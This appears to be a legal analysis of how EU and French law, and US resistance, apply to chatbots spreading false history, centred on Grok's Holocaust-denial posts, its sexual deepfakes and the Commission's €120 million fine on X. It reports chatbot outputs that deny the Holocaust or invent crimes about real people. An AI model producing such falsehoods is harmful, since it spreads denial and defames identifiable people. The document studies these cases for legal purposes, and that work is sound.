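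Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models, such as the one behind Grok, must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and recent versions of Grok almost certainly exceed that threshold.

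Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must stem from a model's advanced capabilities and affect the EU on a large scale. The preamble includes "illegal, false, or discriminatory content" among its examples, but the voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance focuses on four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The last concerns attempts to distort the beliefs of large populations. A government that used a chatbot to spread its own version of a massacre might create such a risk, but an occasional false answer about the Bataclan would not.

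The Act's transparency rules require companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that other software can detect. These rules don't require the text to be accurate, so Grok's false post about Auschwitz could have complied with them. Article 15 requires accuracy only of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or mark exams. A general chatbot does not become high-risk by answering questions about history. The Act also prohibits deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but a wrong answer alone falls far short of that.

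*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, postponing some duties and adding two prohibitions. The timetable is now as follows.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to fine those developers; duty to tell users they are dealing with AI; marking of output from new systems |
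| 2 December 2026 | Marking of output from systems already on the market before August 2026; ban on AI "nudification" and child abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk systems, in two stages |

The amendments also gave the AI Office, a department of the Commission, sole responsibility for most chatbots whose maker also developed the underlying model, and for AI systems built into designated platforms and search engines. It therefore supervises Grok on X and in the separate Grok app. The office can demand access to a system, inspect business premises in the Union and impose fines.

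### The ban on "nudification"

The EU can forbid a particular kind of AI output when legislators agree on what it is, as the two new prohibitions show. One covers realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not consented, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. Both took effect eleven months after the scandal over Grok's sexual deepfakes.

A developer breaks either ban only if it intends its system to produce such material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards, such as filters and training to refuse. Users break the bans only if they use the system to produce such material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

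Legislators could use this structure for Holocaust denial. A developer would then have to show that it had tested its chatbot and added safeguards. Nobody would have to prove that an engineer meant to deny the Holocaust, which is the main difficulty in the French criminal case.

But such a ban would be harder to justify and apply. The preamble to the 2026 regulation describes the new prohibitions as "closely tailored", partly because they exclude images made with consent and protect identifiable people. Member states disagree on whether denial alone should be a crime, and text filters would block some legitimate history. A ban limited to the Nazi genocide might overcome these objections, but a general ban on false history would require an official version of every disputed event.

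### When someone else runs the model

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numerical values it learned in training, so that others can download and run it. xAI did this with its first Grok model in 2024. The developer cannot recall the downloaded copies or control their instructions, filters or answers.

The AI Act therefore divides responsibility between the company that builds the chatbot and the developer of the underlying model. If a small company in Lyon builds a history chatbot on a downloaded model, the company must follow the transparency rules. A national authority supervises it, because the AI Office normally has sole responsibility only when the same business made both the system and the model. The original developer keeps its duties for the model, but is exempt from the documentation duties if it uses a free and open-source licence and the model does not pose a systemic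 risk.

The new bans also cover open models, although under the preamble, what corrections are reasonable depends partly on how the developer released the system. A company that runs its chatbot on its own servers can add a filter quickly, but the developer of a published model can only release a safer version, which people may not install.

The Digital Services Act offers little help here, because publishing weights does not make a developer an intermediary for the answers that other people's copies produce. A website that stores the files for the developer is a host, but the files contain numbers, not readable Holocaust denial. Someone who runs the model on a laptop and reads a false answer alone is outside all these rules. If they post the answer publicly in French, the denial offence can apply to them.

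### The right to accurate personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies, under Article 5, to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase what is wrong. The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has used this rule against OpenAI twice.

The first complaint, in April 2024, was about a public figure's date of birth. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI answered that it could not correct the date and could only block it for certain prompts. The second was about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT about himself. ChatGPT falsely said he had been convicted of murdering two of his children, but it also gave his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. In March 2025, noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, and to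 fine the company. By then ChatGPT had begun searching the web for information about people and no longer repeated the story.

Neither complaint had led to a decision by October 2026. Under data protection law, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment normally takes the lead, which for OpenAI means Ireland. According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the first complaint moved from Austria to Dublin, where the Irish authority passed it to a complaints unit in January 2025, almost nine months after noyb had filed it. The Norwegian complaint is now in Dublin too. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* addresses the prior legal question of whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data at all, and argues that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. Holmen's case seems strong on that test, because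 ChatGPT presented the invented crime as fact and included details that identified him.

Regulators have achieved little so far in other cases. DPC (2026), a decision of the Irish authority, describes a different complaint, which was settled after OpenAI provided the data the person had requested and promised to filter that person's verified data out of future training. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that regulators have issued one fine and that none still stands. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* does not list the accuracy principle among the breaches, so even the Italian case would not have settled the point.

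Still, the rule could help a living Bataclan survivor. If a chatbot named her and claimed that the attackers had mutilated her, she could demand that the company correct or erase the claim, and complain to the French authority if it refused. She would not have to show that the claim damaged her reputation or that anyone intended to harm her, and the three-month limit for defamation would not apply. François Molins, the former prosecutor, could do the same if a chatbot claimed that he had confirmed the torture story. Such a correction would also fix a small part of the historical record.

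The GDPR does not protect the dead, although member states may make their own rules for them. French law lets heirs close a dead person's accounts and have records updated to show the death, but gives them no general right to correct a false account of how the person died. A mother could act if a chatbot falsely claimed that she had identified her son's mutilated body, because the claim is also about her.

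Neither of Grok's actual answers contained a false statement about an identifiable living person. Even when the accuracy rule applies, a company that blocks a survivor's name stops one false claim, but its chatbot can still repeat the rumour about the attack to the next user.

### Which rules reach which chatbot?

| Regime | Built-in chatbot (Grok on X) | Stand-alone chatbot | Open-weight model run by someone else |
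|---|---|---|---|
| French denial offence | Covers public replies; who is responsible is disputed | Probably only if someone publishes the answer | Whoever publishes the answer |
| Systemic-risk duties under the Digital Services Act | Yes, through X | Only after designation; ChatGPT from January 2027 | No, unless it is part of a designated service |
| AI Act duties on the model | xAI | The model's developer | The original developer, with fewer duties for some open-source models |
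| AI Act transparency rules | Yes | Yes | Whoever offers a chatbot built on it |
| GDPR accuracy rule | False claims about identifiable living people | The same | The same, but not for purely private use |

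## What has the European Commission's action against X established?

The Commission has found that X broke three rules of the Digital Services Act on honest design and transparency, and X is contesting that finding in court. The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025. Its decision was not based on Grok's Auschwitz post, which had appeared 18 days earlier. The Commission opened a separate investigation of Grok in January 2026 but has not yet made any findings in it.

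### The three breaches

Twitter introduced "verified" accounts in 2009 to protect public figures from impersonation, and it checked who was behind an account before adding a blue checkmark. In November 2022, days after Musk bought the company, it began selling the checkmark for about $8 a month. The European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025) recounts that impersonators of Donald Trump, the basketball player LeBron James and the drug company Eli Lilly soon appeared, and that Twitter suspended sales after two days. It resumed them in December with extra conditions.

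Article 25 of the Act forbids platforms from designing interfaces that deceive users. The Commission found that X had kept the look of the old checkmark but dropped most of the checks behind it. X's reviewers spent an average of only 53 to 79 seconds on each application, according to *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026). Users had to click three times and open a separate help page to learn what the checkmark now meant.

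The Act also requires very large platforms to keep a searchable public archive of advertisements. Users of X's archive had to choose one country and one advertiser, so they couldn't search by subject or discover a campaign whose advertiser they didn't already know. Each report took 3 minutes and 20 seconds, even if it was empty, because the browser had to complete 100 two-second checks first. A French research institute looked for the advertisements shown to a sample of French users and found only 58 per cent of them in the archive.

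The last breach concerned the right of researchers who study systemic risks to get public data from the largest platforms. X approved no applications before 26 January 2024 and had rejected 95.8 per cent by that May. Its terms also forbade scraping, the automated copying of public pages. This breach matters most for the study of false history, because counting how often Grok denies the Holocaust in public replies would require this kind of data. The Commission found that X had withheld the data, but made no finding about Grok's replies.

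### How the Commission arrived at €120 million

The fine consists of €45 million for the checkmark, €35 million for the advertising archive and €40 million for the restrictions on researchers. The Commission considered the checkmark "particularly serious" because it deceived users directly. The other two breaches harmed users indirectly, by obstructing outside scrutiny.

All three breaches had lasted at least 27 months, since the Act's strictest duties began to apply to X in August 2023. The Commission also cited X's size and the need to deter a group with Musk's resources. X had about 109 million monthly users in the EU when the Commission sent its preliminary findings in July 2024. In X's favour, the Commission took into account that the law was new and that this was the first decision of its kind.

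The Commission found that X had acted intentionally "or, at the very least, negligently", either of which is enough for a fine. It gave no formula for calculating the amount. The public text also redacts the turnover figures, which makes it hard to judge how severe the fine is. X supplied the turnover of X Holdings, an American company that owns the platform, but not that of all the businesses Musk controls. The Commission concluded that the fine was well below the legal maximum of 6 per cent of turnover, even if only X Holdings counted.

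### Why the fine is no precedent on historical claims

The €120 million fine covers only the transparency cases against X. Some accounts wrongly treat it as a penalty for failing to police speech. The Jerusalem Post's *US clashes with EU over $136 million fine*, for example, traces the dispute to an investigation that found X was not doing enough about illegal and harmful content. The Commission did open an inquiry into illegal content and information manipulation alongside the transparency cases in December 2023, but that inquiry was still open in January 2026, according to Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. As part of it, the Commission had asked X about the risks of AI-generated content as early as March 2024.

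ADF, an American legal campaign group that supports X's appeal, makes the same mistake in arguing against the Commission. In ADF's *X v. The European Commission*, one of its lawyers argues that the Commission is targeting X because X is committed to free speech and the Commission "demands censorship". But the Commission did not order X to delete or correct any posts, and X could comply fully with the decision while Grok kept repeating the Bataclan rumour. The censorship objection is more relevant to the Grok investigation, in which the Commission may have to judge how X controls what its chatbot writes.

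A lawyer might still try to extend the reasoning about the checkmark to Grok. X gave accounts a sign of authenticity without doing the checks that users associated with it. If X labelled Grok's replies as verified facts without verifying them, that label might also breach Article 25. The Commission would have to show that the label misled people about Grok's reliability. It would not need to rule on what happened at Auschwitz or the Bataclan, except perhaps to give examples of errors.

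### Publication and the action plan

The decision first became public at the end of January 2026, when the Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives released a copy marked for distribution only on a "need to know" basis. The Commission published its own version in May, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026). Fabbri argues that outsiders could repeat most of the tests behind the findings, which weakens the case for keeping such decisions secret.

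The Commission gave X 60 working days to explain how it would fix the checkmark and 90 to do it. X also had to submit an action plan for the advertising archive and researchers' access. If it missed these deadlines, it could have to pay more for each day of delay.

On 15 July 2026 the EU announced that it had accepted X's plan, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X promised a faster archive with better search. It also promised to give eligible researchers free data, decide on their applications more quickly, and stop banning them from scraping.

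The national regulators' joint board had advised on 15 June that the changes were only partly adequate and that the plan as a whole was insufficient because its audit arrangements were weak. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) says that the Commission clarified several points in response and told X to take them into account. X has six months to carry out the plan, until about mid-January 2027, and must then submit an independent audit. Researchers may therefore soon be able to study Grok's public replies more systematically, but the plan does not require X to make those replies more accurate.

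### What the Commission has said about Grok and the Holocaust

The Commission knew of Grok's statements about the Holocaust well before the Auschwitz post. In July 2025 Euronews reported that Grok had called itself "sceptical" that the Nazis killed six million Jews and had wrongly claimed that there was no "primary evidence". Poland's digital minister asked Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, to investigate X. According to a press release reproduced by IT-Online, the Commission sent X a formal request for information about Grok on 19 September, including questions about its antisemitic posts from the middle of the year.

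Two months later, Grok generated the claim that the gas chambers were for disinfection. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, called Grok's output "appalling" and contrary to Europe's fundamental rights and values. Reuters' *EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok* (2025) also quotes him as saying that X "has the obligation to take action against risks relating to Grok". Newman (2025), in *EU looking into X's AI chatbot over 'appalling' Holocaust denial reports*, confirms that the Commission had contacted X about the alleged denial of the gas chambers.

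Regnier's words show that the Commission thought the risk rules covered Grok on X, but a spokesperson's comment is not a finding that X broke them. It is also unclear what the Commission did next about the Auschwitz post. The Record reports that when the scandal over sexual deepfakes began in January 2026, Regnier mentioned an earlier request for information about Grok's Holocaust material. If he meant the September request, it came too early to cover the Auschwitz post. The Commission generally keeps such requests confidential, so it may have sent another.

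### The Grok investigation

On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform in the EU. It also extended its 2023 investigation to look further at how X recommends posts. The deepfakes prompted the new case and take up most of its description. In its summary, the Commission names manipulated sexual images, including possible child abuse material, gender-based violence, and serious harm to physical and mental well-being.

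The summary doesn't mention Holocaust denial or antisemitism. The fuller press release mentions Grok's antisemitic posts only as background, when describing the September request. However, the Commission is investigating the spread of illegal content in general and gives sexual images as an example, so it could use the Auschwitz post as evidence without opening a new case. It could also find X in breach over the deepfakes alone, without discussing the Holocaust.

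The Bataclan answer is less likely to be part of the Commission's case, because it was lawful in France and the summary does not list harm to civic discourse among the risks under investigation. To include it, the Commission would have to widen its inquiry or show that such answers seriously harm people's well-being.

The Commission had published no preliminary findings by early December 2026. Vergnolle, writing on 3 December, treats the investigation as pending and calls it a critical stress test for the Act. She asks what Europe can expect with more contested content if regulators cannot enforce the law in a case about child abuse images. The comparison applies here because member states agree about such images but disagree about denial.

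Earlier cases suggest that the investigation could last for years. The Commission took seven months to reach preliminary findings on X's transparency and another 17 to impose the fine. At the same pace, a decision on Grok would come in January 2028. But those breaches were fairly simple to prove, since officials could test the advertising archive themselves. The case about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram concerns risk assessment, as the Grok case does, and there the Commission needed more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings.

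### Who is the "provider" of X?

The Act places its duties on the "provider" of a service but never defines the word. X argued that its only provider in the EU was the Dublin company, X Internet Unlimited Company. The Commission also included three owners: X Holdings, X.AI Holdings and Musk. It made all four jointly and severally liable, which means it can demand the full amount from any of them.

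The Commission fined X.AI Holdings as an owner of X, not as the parent of Grok's developer. It became the parent of both companies when Musk merged his businesses in March 2025.

The Commission argued that in ordinary language a provider is anyone who provides a service, and that the Act regulates an activity whatever the legal structure behind it. If a parent company takes the important decisions, an order addressed only to its subsidiary may achieve nothing. The Commission also relied on EU competition law, which treats companies under common control as a single economic unit. A company that owns all of another's shares is presumed to control its conduct unless it proves otherwise.

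In Musk's case, the Commission cited his control of the companies and his own posts on the platform. He announced the new checkmark policy in a November 2022 post, and in February 2023 he posted about charging for bulk access to data, a change that ended the old programme for researchers. Both posts concerned conduct for which the Commission later imposed a fine, so they are more persuasive evidence than share ownership alone.

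X replied that the Commission's 2023 decision designating X as a very large platform was addressed only to the Dublin company, and that EU decisions bind only those they are addressed to. It added that only the company running the service could perform the duties. After the merger, it told the Commission that the Dublin company would have exclusive authority over X in the Union. The Commission answered that it designates services, not companies, and that it has no power to investigate ownership before a designation.

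The Commission has the better practical argument, because a law about how a platform works would be weak if the person who decided how it worked could leave all responsibility to a subsidiary. X's textual argument is harder to dismiss. The Act defines turnover using the word "undertaking", a competition-law term that can cover a whole group, but that definition governs the maximum fine, not who must pay it. X can also point out that the Digital Markets Act, which the EU adopted in the same year, expressly imposes duties on undertakings, so the legislators knew the broader word when they chose "provider" for this Act.

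### The three court actions

On 16 February 2026 the parties filed three actions at the EU's General Court, which hears challenges to Commission decisions. The Dublin company and X Holdings filed T-113/26, X.AI Holdings filed T-120/26, and Musk filed T-121/26, according to Heise's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*.

The court published notices of the cases in May. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), the notice for X.AI Holdings, sets out eight grounds. In three, the company disputes its liability as provider. In another three, it argues that the Commission read the rules on deceptive design, advertising archives and researchers too broadly. The other two concern the company's procedural rights and the calculation of the fine. X.AI Holdings wants the court to annul the whole decision or, failing that, to remove the company from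 it or cancel or reduce the fines.

MLex's *Details of X’s Digital Services Act appeal published in EU Official Journal* (2026) summarises similar complaints across the three cases about liability, evidence and access to the file. It also mentions a "plea of illegality", an argument that the rule behind a decision is itself invalid. If that plea succeeded, it could affect other platforms, depending on which rule the court set aside.

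One of X.AI Holdings' best arguments may be its narrower complaint that the Commission fined it without first formally sending it the objections. The Commission addressed its preliminary findings of July 2024 to the Dublin company, X Holdings and Musk, eight months before X.AI Holdings became the parent. In competition cases, the EU courts require the Commission to send its objections to each company it intends to fine.

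The other complaint is about the period of liability. The Commission held X.AI Holdings liable for fines covering 27 months of breaches, although it had owned X for only about eight of them. The company says it did not yet exist for part of that period. The court could accept either complaint and still uphold the fines against the others held liable.

### The American request to intervene

On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department said it had asked the General Court for permission to intervene in support of X and Musk. Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate accused the Commission of trying to reach "American companies not present or operating within its jurisdiction". Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the department also warned the fine could have "significant implications" for other American platforms. According to The Jerusalem Post, the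 department also objected that the Commission had ignored the "corporate veil", the principle that a company's debts and faults are its own and not its owners'.

The American argument is about jurisdiction to prescribe, and it has little force against the Dublin company, which is established in the EU and serves people there. It is stronger for X Holdings, X.AI Holdings and Musk, because the Commission bases their liability on control of a European subsidiary. But the Court of Justice accepted that basis in 1972, when it upheld a competition fine on ICI, a British chemicals company, because ICI controlled subsidiaries inside the European Community, which the United Kingdom had not yet joined. The General Court must decide whether the same approach applies under the Digital Services Act.

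The Commission answered the next day. Regnier told reporters that the EU had a "sovereign right" to draft laws to protect its citizens and that the Commission was enforcing them objectively. He added that the Commission had plenty of evidence and that the court would decide, and he called the judges "fully independent", according to AFP's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026). His remarks defended the law and the evidence against X. The decision itself gives the detailed reasons why the owners are liable.

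The court may refuse the United States' request to intervene. EU member states have a right to intervene in such cases, but a country outside the Union must show an interest in the result. EU judges normally require a direct interest in whether the contested decision stands, and concern about how its reasoning might affect other companies may not be enough. If the court admits the United States, it can support X's claim for annulment but cannot add claims of its own.

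### What a judgment would change

If the General Court accepts the Commission's interpretation of "provider", the Commission could address a decision on Grok to the companies that control both the platform and the model. X would then struggle to argue that another company was responsible for changes to the model. Because SpaceX has since taken over the group, the Commission might also try to address the decision to SpaceX.

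The maximum fine would also be larger if the whole group's turnover counted. Suppose the Dublin company had a turnover of €1 billion and the group €20 billion. The 6 per cent limit for one breach would be €60 million if only the Dublin company counted, as X contends, but €1.2 billion if the whole group did.

If the court rejects the Commission's reading, Musk and the American companies could escape liability even if the fine against the Dublin company stands. The Dublin company would still have to assess and reduce the risks of Grok on X, but the Commission would depend on that subsidiary to get changes from its American owners. The threat of a fine would be weaker if the court also accepted X's view of turnover.

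The court might instead annul the fines because the Commission misread the rules on checkmarks, archives or research data. The Grok investigation could still continue, since it is based on separate duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. The losing side could appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law, so the meaning of "provider" may still be unsettled when the Commission is ready to decide on Grok.

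A judgment for the Commission would not make Musk guilty in Paris, because French criminal law holds people responsible only for their own conduct and does not treat several companies and their owner as one economic unit.

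## What can a state do when the company and its home government refuse to cooperate?

A state can still act against the company's offices, staff or income on its territory, or block its users' connections to the service. It can also make travel risky for the company's managers. But American courts don't normally enforce foreign fines, and the American government doesn't extradite people for speech that American law protects. In 2000, a Paris judge issued orders against Yahoo. No American court enforced them, yet Yahoo stopped much of what they prohibited.

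### The French orders against Yahoo

In April 2000 LICRA, a French association that campaigns against racism and antisemitism, complained to Yahoo's headquarters in California that people could buy hundreds of Nazi objects through its site every day. LICRA then sued in Paris, and UEJF, the union of Jewish students, joined the case. Yahoo's French subsidiary had its own site, which followed French rules. The auctions were on Yahoo.com, an English-language site for Americans. It ran on servers in California, but anyone in France could open it.

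According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (2006) in *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme*, the Paris judge ordered Yahoo on 22 May to make it impossible for people in France to reach the Nazi auctions or any other page that defended Nazism or contested Nazi crimes. Yahoo objected that it could not technically comply in full, so the judge asked three experts whether that was true.

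The experts estimated that Yahoo could recognise about 70 per cent of users in France from their internet addresses, as it was already doing to show them advertisements in French. Two of the experts thought that asking visitors to the auctions to state their nationality would identify another 20 per cent, bringing the total to almost 90 per cent. The third doubted that so many people would answer truthfully. For sites that denied the Holocaust, the experts proposed nothing beyond identifying users by internet address, because the complaint had not described those sites precisely enough.

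On 20 November the judge gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs (about €15,000) for each day of delay. The judge also found that the French subsidiary had largely obeyed the first order. Yahoo did not pursue an appeal in France. A month later it sued the two associations in a federal court in California and asked the court to declare that the orders had no effect in the United States.

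### What the American courts did and did not decide

Yahoo won at first, when the district court held in *Yahoo!, Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme* on 7 November 2001 that the First Amendment barred enforcement of the orders in the United States.

On 12 January 2006, eleven appeal judges overturned that judgment by six votes to five and dismissed Yahoo's suit, but the six disagreed on the reason. Three thought that a Californian court had no power over the French associations. The other three thought it had that power but considered the suit premature, because only the French court could say whether Yahoo was still in breach. The five dissenters would have decided the case.

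Eight of the eleven appeal court judges decided that an American company can sue foreign groups in its home court if they obtain orders like the French ones against it. The same eight thought it extremely unlikely that an American court would ever collect the daily penalty. The court did not decide whether the French orders violated the First Amendment, and it did not hold that Yahoo had to obey them.

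The three judges who thought the suit premature also stressed that the orders concerned only users in France. They wrote that if the orders had required Yahoo to block Americans, it would have been a "different and much easier case", and they would have been inclined to side with Yahoo. They were unsure whether the First Amendment gives a company any right to show people in France what French law forbids.

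An order to hide Grok's Auschwitz post in France would raise the uncertain question. An order to retrain the model would also change what Americans read, so xAI could argue that this order is the easier case.

### What Yahoo did in practice

Early in 2001 Yahoo banned auctions and classified advertisements for items that promote or glorify hateful and violent groups, insisting that it had its own reasons. The ban went further than the French judge had asked because it applied to everyone, including Americans. But the district court still found copies of *Mein Kampf* and Nazi-era stamps and coins on sale, and Yahoo's search engine still led to sites that denied the Holocaust.

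LICRA and UEJF accepted this as "substantial compliance" and never asked the French court to impose the penalty, but they refused to give up the orders in case Yahoo returned to its "old ways". In a separate criminal case, a Paris court acquitted Yahoo's former chief executive, Timothy Koogle, in 2003.

The timing suggests that the French case influenced Yahoo, but bad publicity may have mattered as much as the threat of a penalty. The worldwide ban also illustrates a danger that press groups raised in the appeal, where they argued that enforcing such orders would force companies to restrict speech everywhere to the "lowest common denominator" (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Court throws out Yahoo case over French web restrictions*, 2006). Better geo-blocking has since weakened that argument for stored posts.

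### The barriers in American law

Under the First Amendment, the US Supreme Court lets the government punish advocacy of unlawful acts only if the speaker intends to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. Holocaust denial seldom comes close to meeting this test. The Court also does not treat falsehood alone as grounds for punishment. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), it ruled for a man who had lied about receiving the Medal of Honor. Laws against fraud, perjury and defamation remain valid because they require proof of more than falsehood.

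The law is less settled on whether a chatbot's words count as anyone's speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output of a chatbot made by the company Character.AI as protected speech. xAI could reply that training and instructing Grok are editorial choices, and that its users have a right to receive information.

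**Foreign penalties.** American courts generally don't enforce other countries' fines, even for conduct that is also unlawful in the United States. This includes fines labelled "civil" if their purpose is to punish an offence against the public. The three appeal judges thought the daily penalty against Yahoo was probably a punishment because it was based on a criminal provision, was meant to deter a threat to public order, and, as they understood it, would be paid to the French state.

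In 2016 the same appeal court treated another French daily penalty differently. The court held that this penalty, which had grown to €2 million in a copyright dispute over photographs of Picasso's works, was not a fine, partly because the money went to the owner of the rights. An association that won money from X might use this precedent, but American courts could still refuse the judgment if they found it repugnant to basic public policy.

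Congress passed the **SPEECH Act** in 2010, after a Saudi businessman won a libel judgment in England against an American author. Under the Act, an American court may enforce a foreign defamation judgment only if the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law does, or if the defendant would have lost under American law too. The defendant can also ask an American court to declare the judgment unenforceable without waiting for the other side to try to enforce it.

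The Act covers defamation and similar claims that a false statement damaged someone's reputation or caused emotional distress. It would apply if a Bataclan survivor won damages in Paris because Grok had falsely said that the attackers mutilated her. It does not cover a criminal conviction for denial or a fine under the Digital Services Act, but the rule against foreign penalties already blocks enforcement of both.

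The extradition treaty between France and the United States requires dual criminality, meaning that it covers only conduct that both countries punish with at least a year in prison. Denial just meets that threshold in France but is lawful in the United States, so the treaty does not cover it. Complicity in distributing child abuse images could qualify, but the treaty does not oblige either country to extradite its own citizens. Even if the United States surrendered Musk over the images, France could not add the denial charge without American consent, because a state may normally try an extradited person only for the offences that justified the extradition.

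### The Justice Department's refusal

When LICRA and UEJF sued Yahoo, US marshals delivered the French court papers to its Californian headquarters. In the case against X, the US government refused to help. According to Reuters, the Justice Department's two-page letter to the French justice ministry is dated 17 April 2026, three days before Musk's scheduled interview. Brussels Signal's *US Justice Department refuses to help French counterpart investigating X* (2026) gives the date as 18 April and adds that the department rejected several requests, including attempts to compel interviews with Musk and other executives.

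The department gave two reasons, which *Musk Snubs French Authorities* (Uren, 2026) quotes from *The Wall Street Journal*. It accused France of using criminal law to regulate "a public square for the free expression of ideas and opinions", contrary to the First Amendment. It also called the requests an effort to "entangle the United States in a politically charged criminal proceeding". The 1998 treaty on mutual legal assistance allows a refusal if a request concerns a political offence or would harm a country's essential interests.

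*Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe* (Sultan and Hummel, 2026) reports that the Paris prosecutor's office replied that it had no knowledge of the letter and that the French constitution guarantees judicial independence. This does not contradict the Justice Department's account, since the department had written to the ministry and not to the prosecutors. An xAI official said the company was "grateful" and hoped France would end a "baseless investigation".

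The American objection fits the denial charge well, because the First Amendment protects what Article 24 bis forbids, but it fits the rest of the case less well. American law also punishes the distribution of child abuse images, and since May 2025 it has been a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. The department treated the investigation as a single dispute about speech, and so also withheld help with conduct that both countries condemn.

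The refusal probably prevents France from getting evidence of the intent behind the Auschwitz post, because xAI's internal messages and the engineers who could explain them are likely in the United States.

### Visa bans and proposed laws

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio also announced that the United States would deny visas to foreigners whom it accuses of censorship. In a statement quoted in TIME's *New U.S. Visa Restrictions Target Foreign Officials Over Social Media ‘Censorship’*, he objected to foreign arrest warrants over posts made on American soil.

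According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), an internal memorandum on the visa policy gave examples of censorship, including fining platforms, threatening arrests over activity on them, and detaining employees who defy moderation demands. The State Department could refuse visas to the officials involved and their close relatives. In July 2025 it used the policy against a Brazilian Supreme Court justice, several colleagues and members of their families.

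On 23 December 2025, less than three weeks after the EU fined X, Rubio barred five more people:

- Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, who had warned Musk in 2024 about penalties under EU law
- Imran Ahmed, who heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate
- Clare Melford, of the Global Disinformation Index, which rated news sites for the risk of disinformation
- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, of HateAid, a German organisation that helps victims of online abuse

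Breton called the ban a "witch hunt" (Bahgat, 2025, *US bans ex-EU commissioner, others over social media rules*). Ahmed, who was living in the United States as a permanent resident, obtained a court order against being detained.

On 14 July 2026 the court in Washington suspended the policy while the case continues. It found that the policy probably violates the First Amendment by penalising people for their views. The plaintiff was an association of researchers. Some of its foreign members had narrowed their work or avoided conferences because they feared losing their right to enter or stay in the United States. French magistrates investigating X are in a different position from these researchers because they exercise state power and do much of what the memorandum describes.

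Some legislators want to go further. The No Censors on our Shores Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in 2025, would put a visa ban on foreign officials into statute. A Wyoming bill, the GRANITE Act, would let people sue foreign governments that try to enforce censorship against them. Such a state law would probably conflict with the federal statute that gives foreign governments immunity from most lawsuits.

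### Offices, staff and money

Yahoo's French subsidiary largely obeyed the Paris judge because it had a business in France to protect. French police could search X's Paris offices, and employees in France can be called as witnesses. But a company under pressure can close its office and withdraw its staff.

In August 2024, X refused to comply with orders from the Brazilian Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes to suspend certain accounts. Moraes froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet business of X's owner, Elon Musk, and on 30 August ordered internet providers to block X throughout the country. He also took about 18 million reais (US$3.3 million) from X and Starlink to pay X's fines. X then appointed a legal representative, suspended the accounts and paid its remaining fines, and the court let it return on 8 October.

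No other state has put so much pressure on X so successfully, but Brazil's measures also did serious harm. Millions of Brazilians lost a lawful service for more than five weeks, and Moraes threatened anyone who evaded the block with fines of 50,000 reais a day. Starlink also paid for the conduct of a legally separate company. A French court would find it hard to justify such a payment, because criminal fines apply only to the person or company convicted.

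The same rule complicates the Paris case. Prosecutors have named X Corp. and two other companies in the group, but not the Dublin company that serves X's European users. If a court fined X Corp., France could look for property that X Corp. owns in France, or ask another EU country to collect the fine there, but it could not simply take the Dublin company's income.

A company with no presence in Europe has even less to fear from regulators there. The French data-protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, €20 million in 2022 and demanded another €5.2 million in 2023 because it had not complied. Clearview had no office in the EU and denied that the authority had jurisdiction over it.

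### Trials in absence and arrest warrants

French criminal courts can try defendants who don't appear. If the summons never reached the defendant, he can have the case reheard after learning of the judgment. The American refusal to help makes it harder to prove that a summons arrived. The courts must also let a lawyer speak for the absent defendant. In *Krombach v. France* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against France because a French court had refused to allow this.

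In 2010 a Milan court convicted three Google managers in their absence over a video of teenagers bullying a disabled boy, and gave them suspended six-month sentences. An appeal court acquitted them in 2012. The managers had not made the video or seen it before it went online, and Musk's lawyers could make a similar argument about Grok's post.

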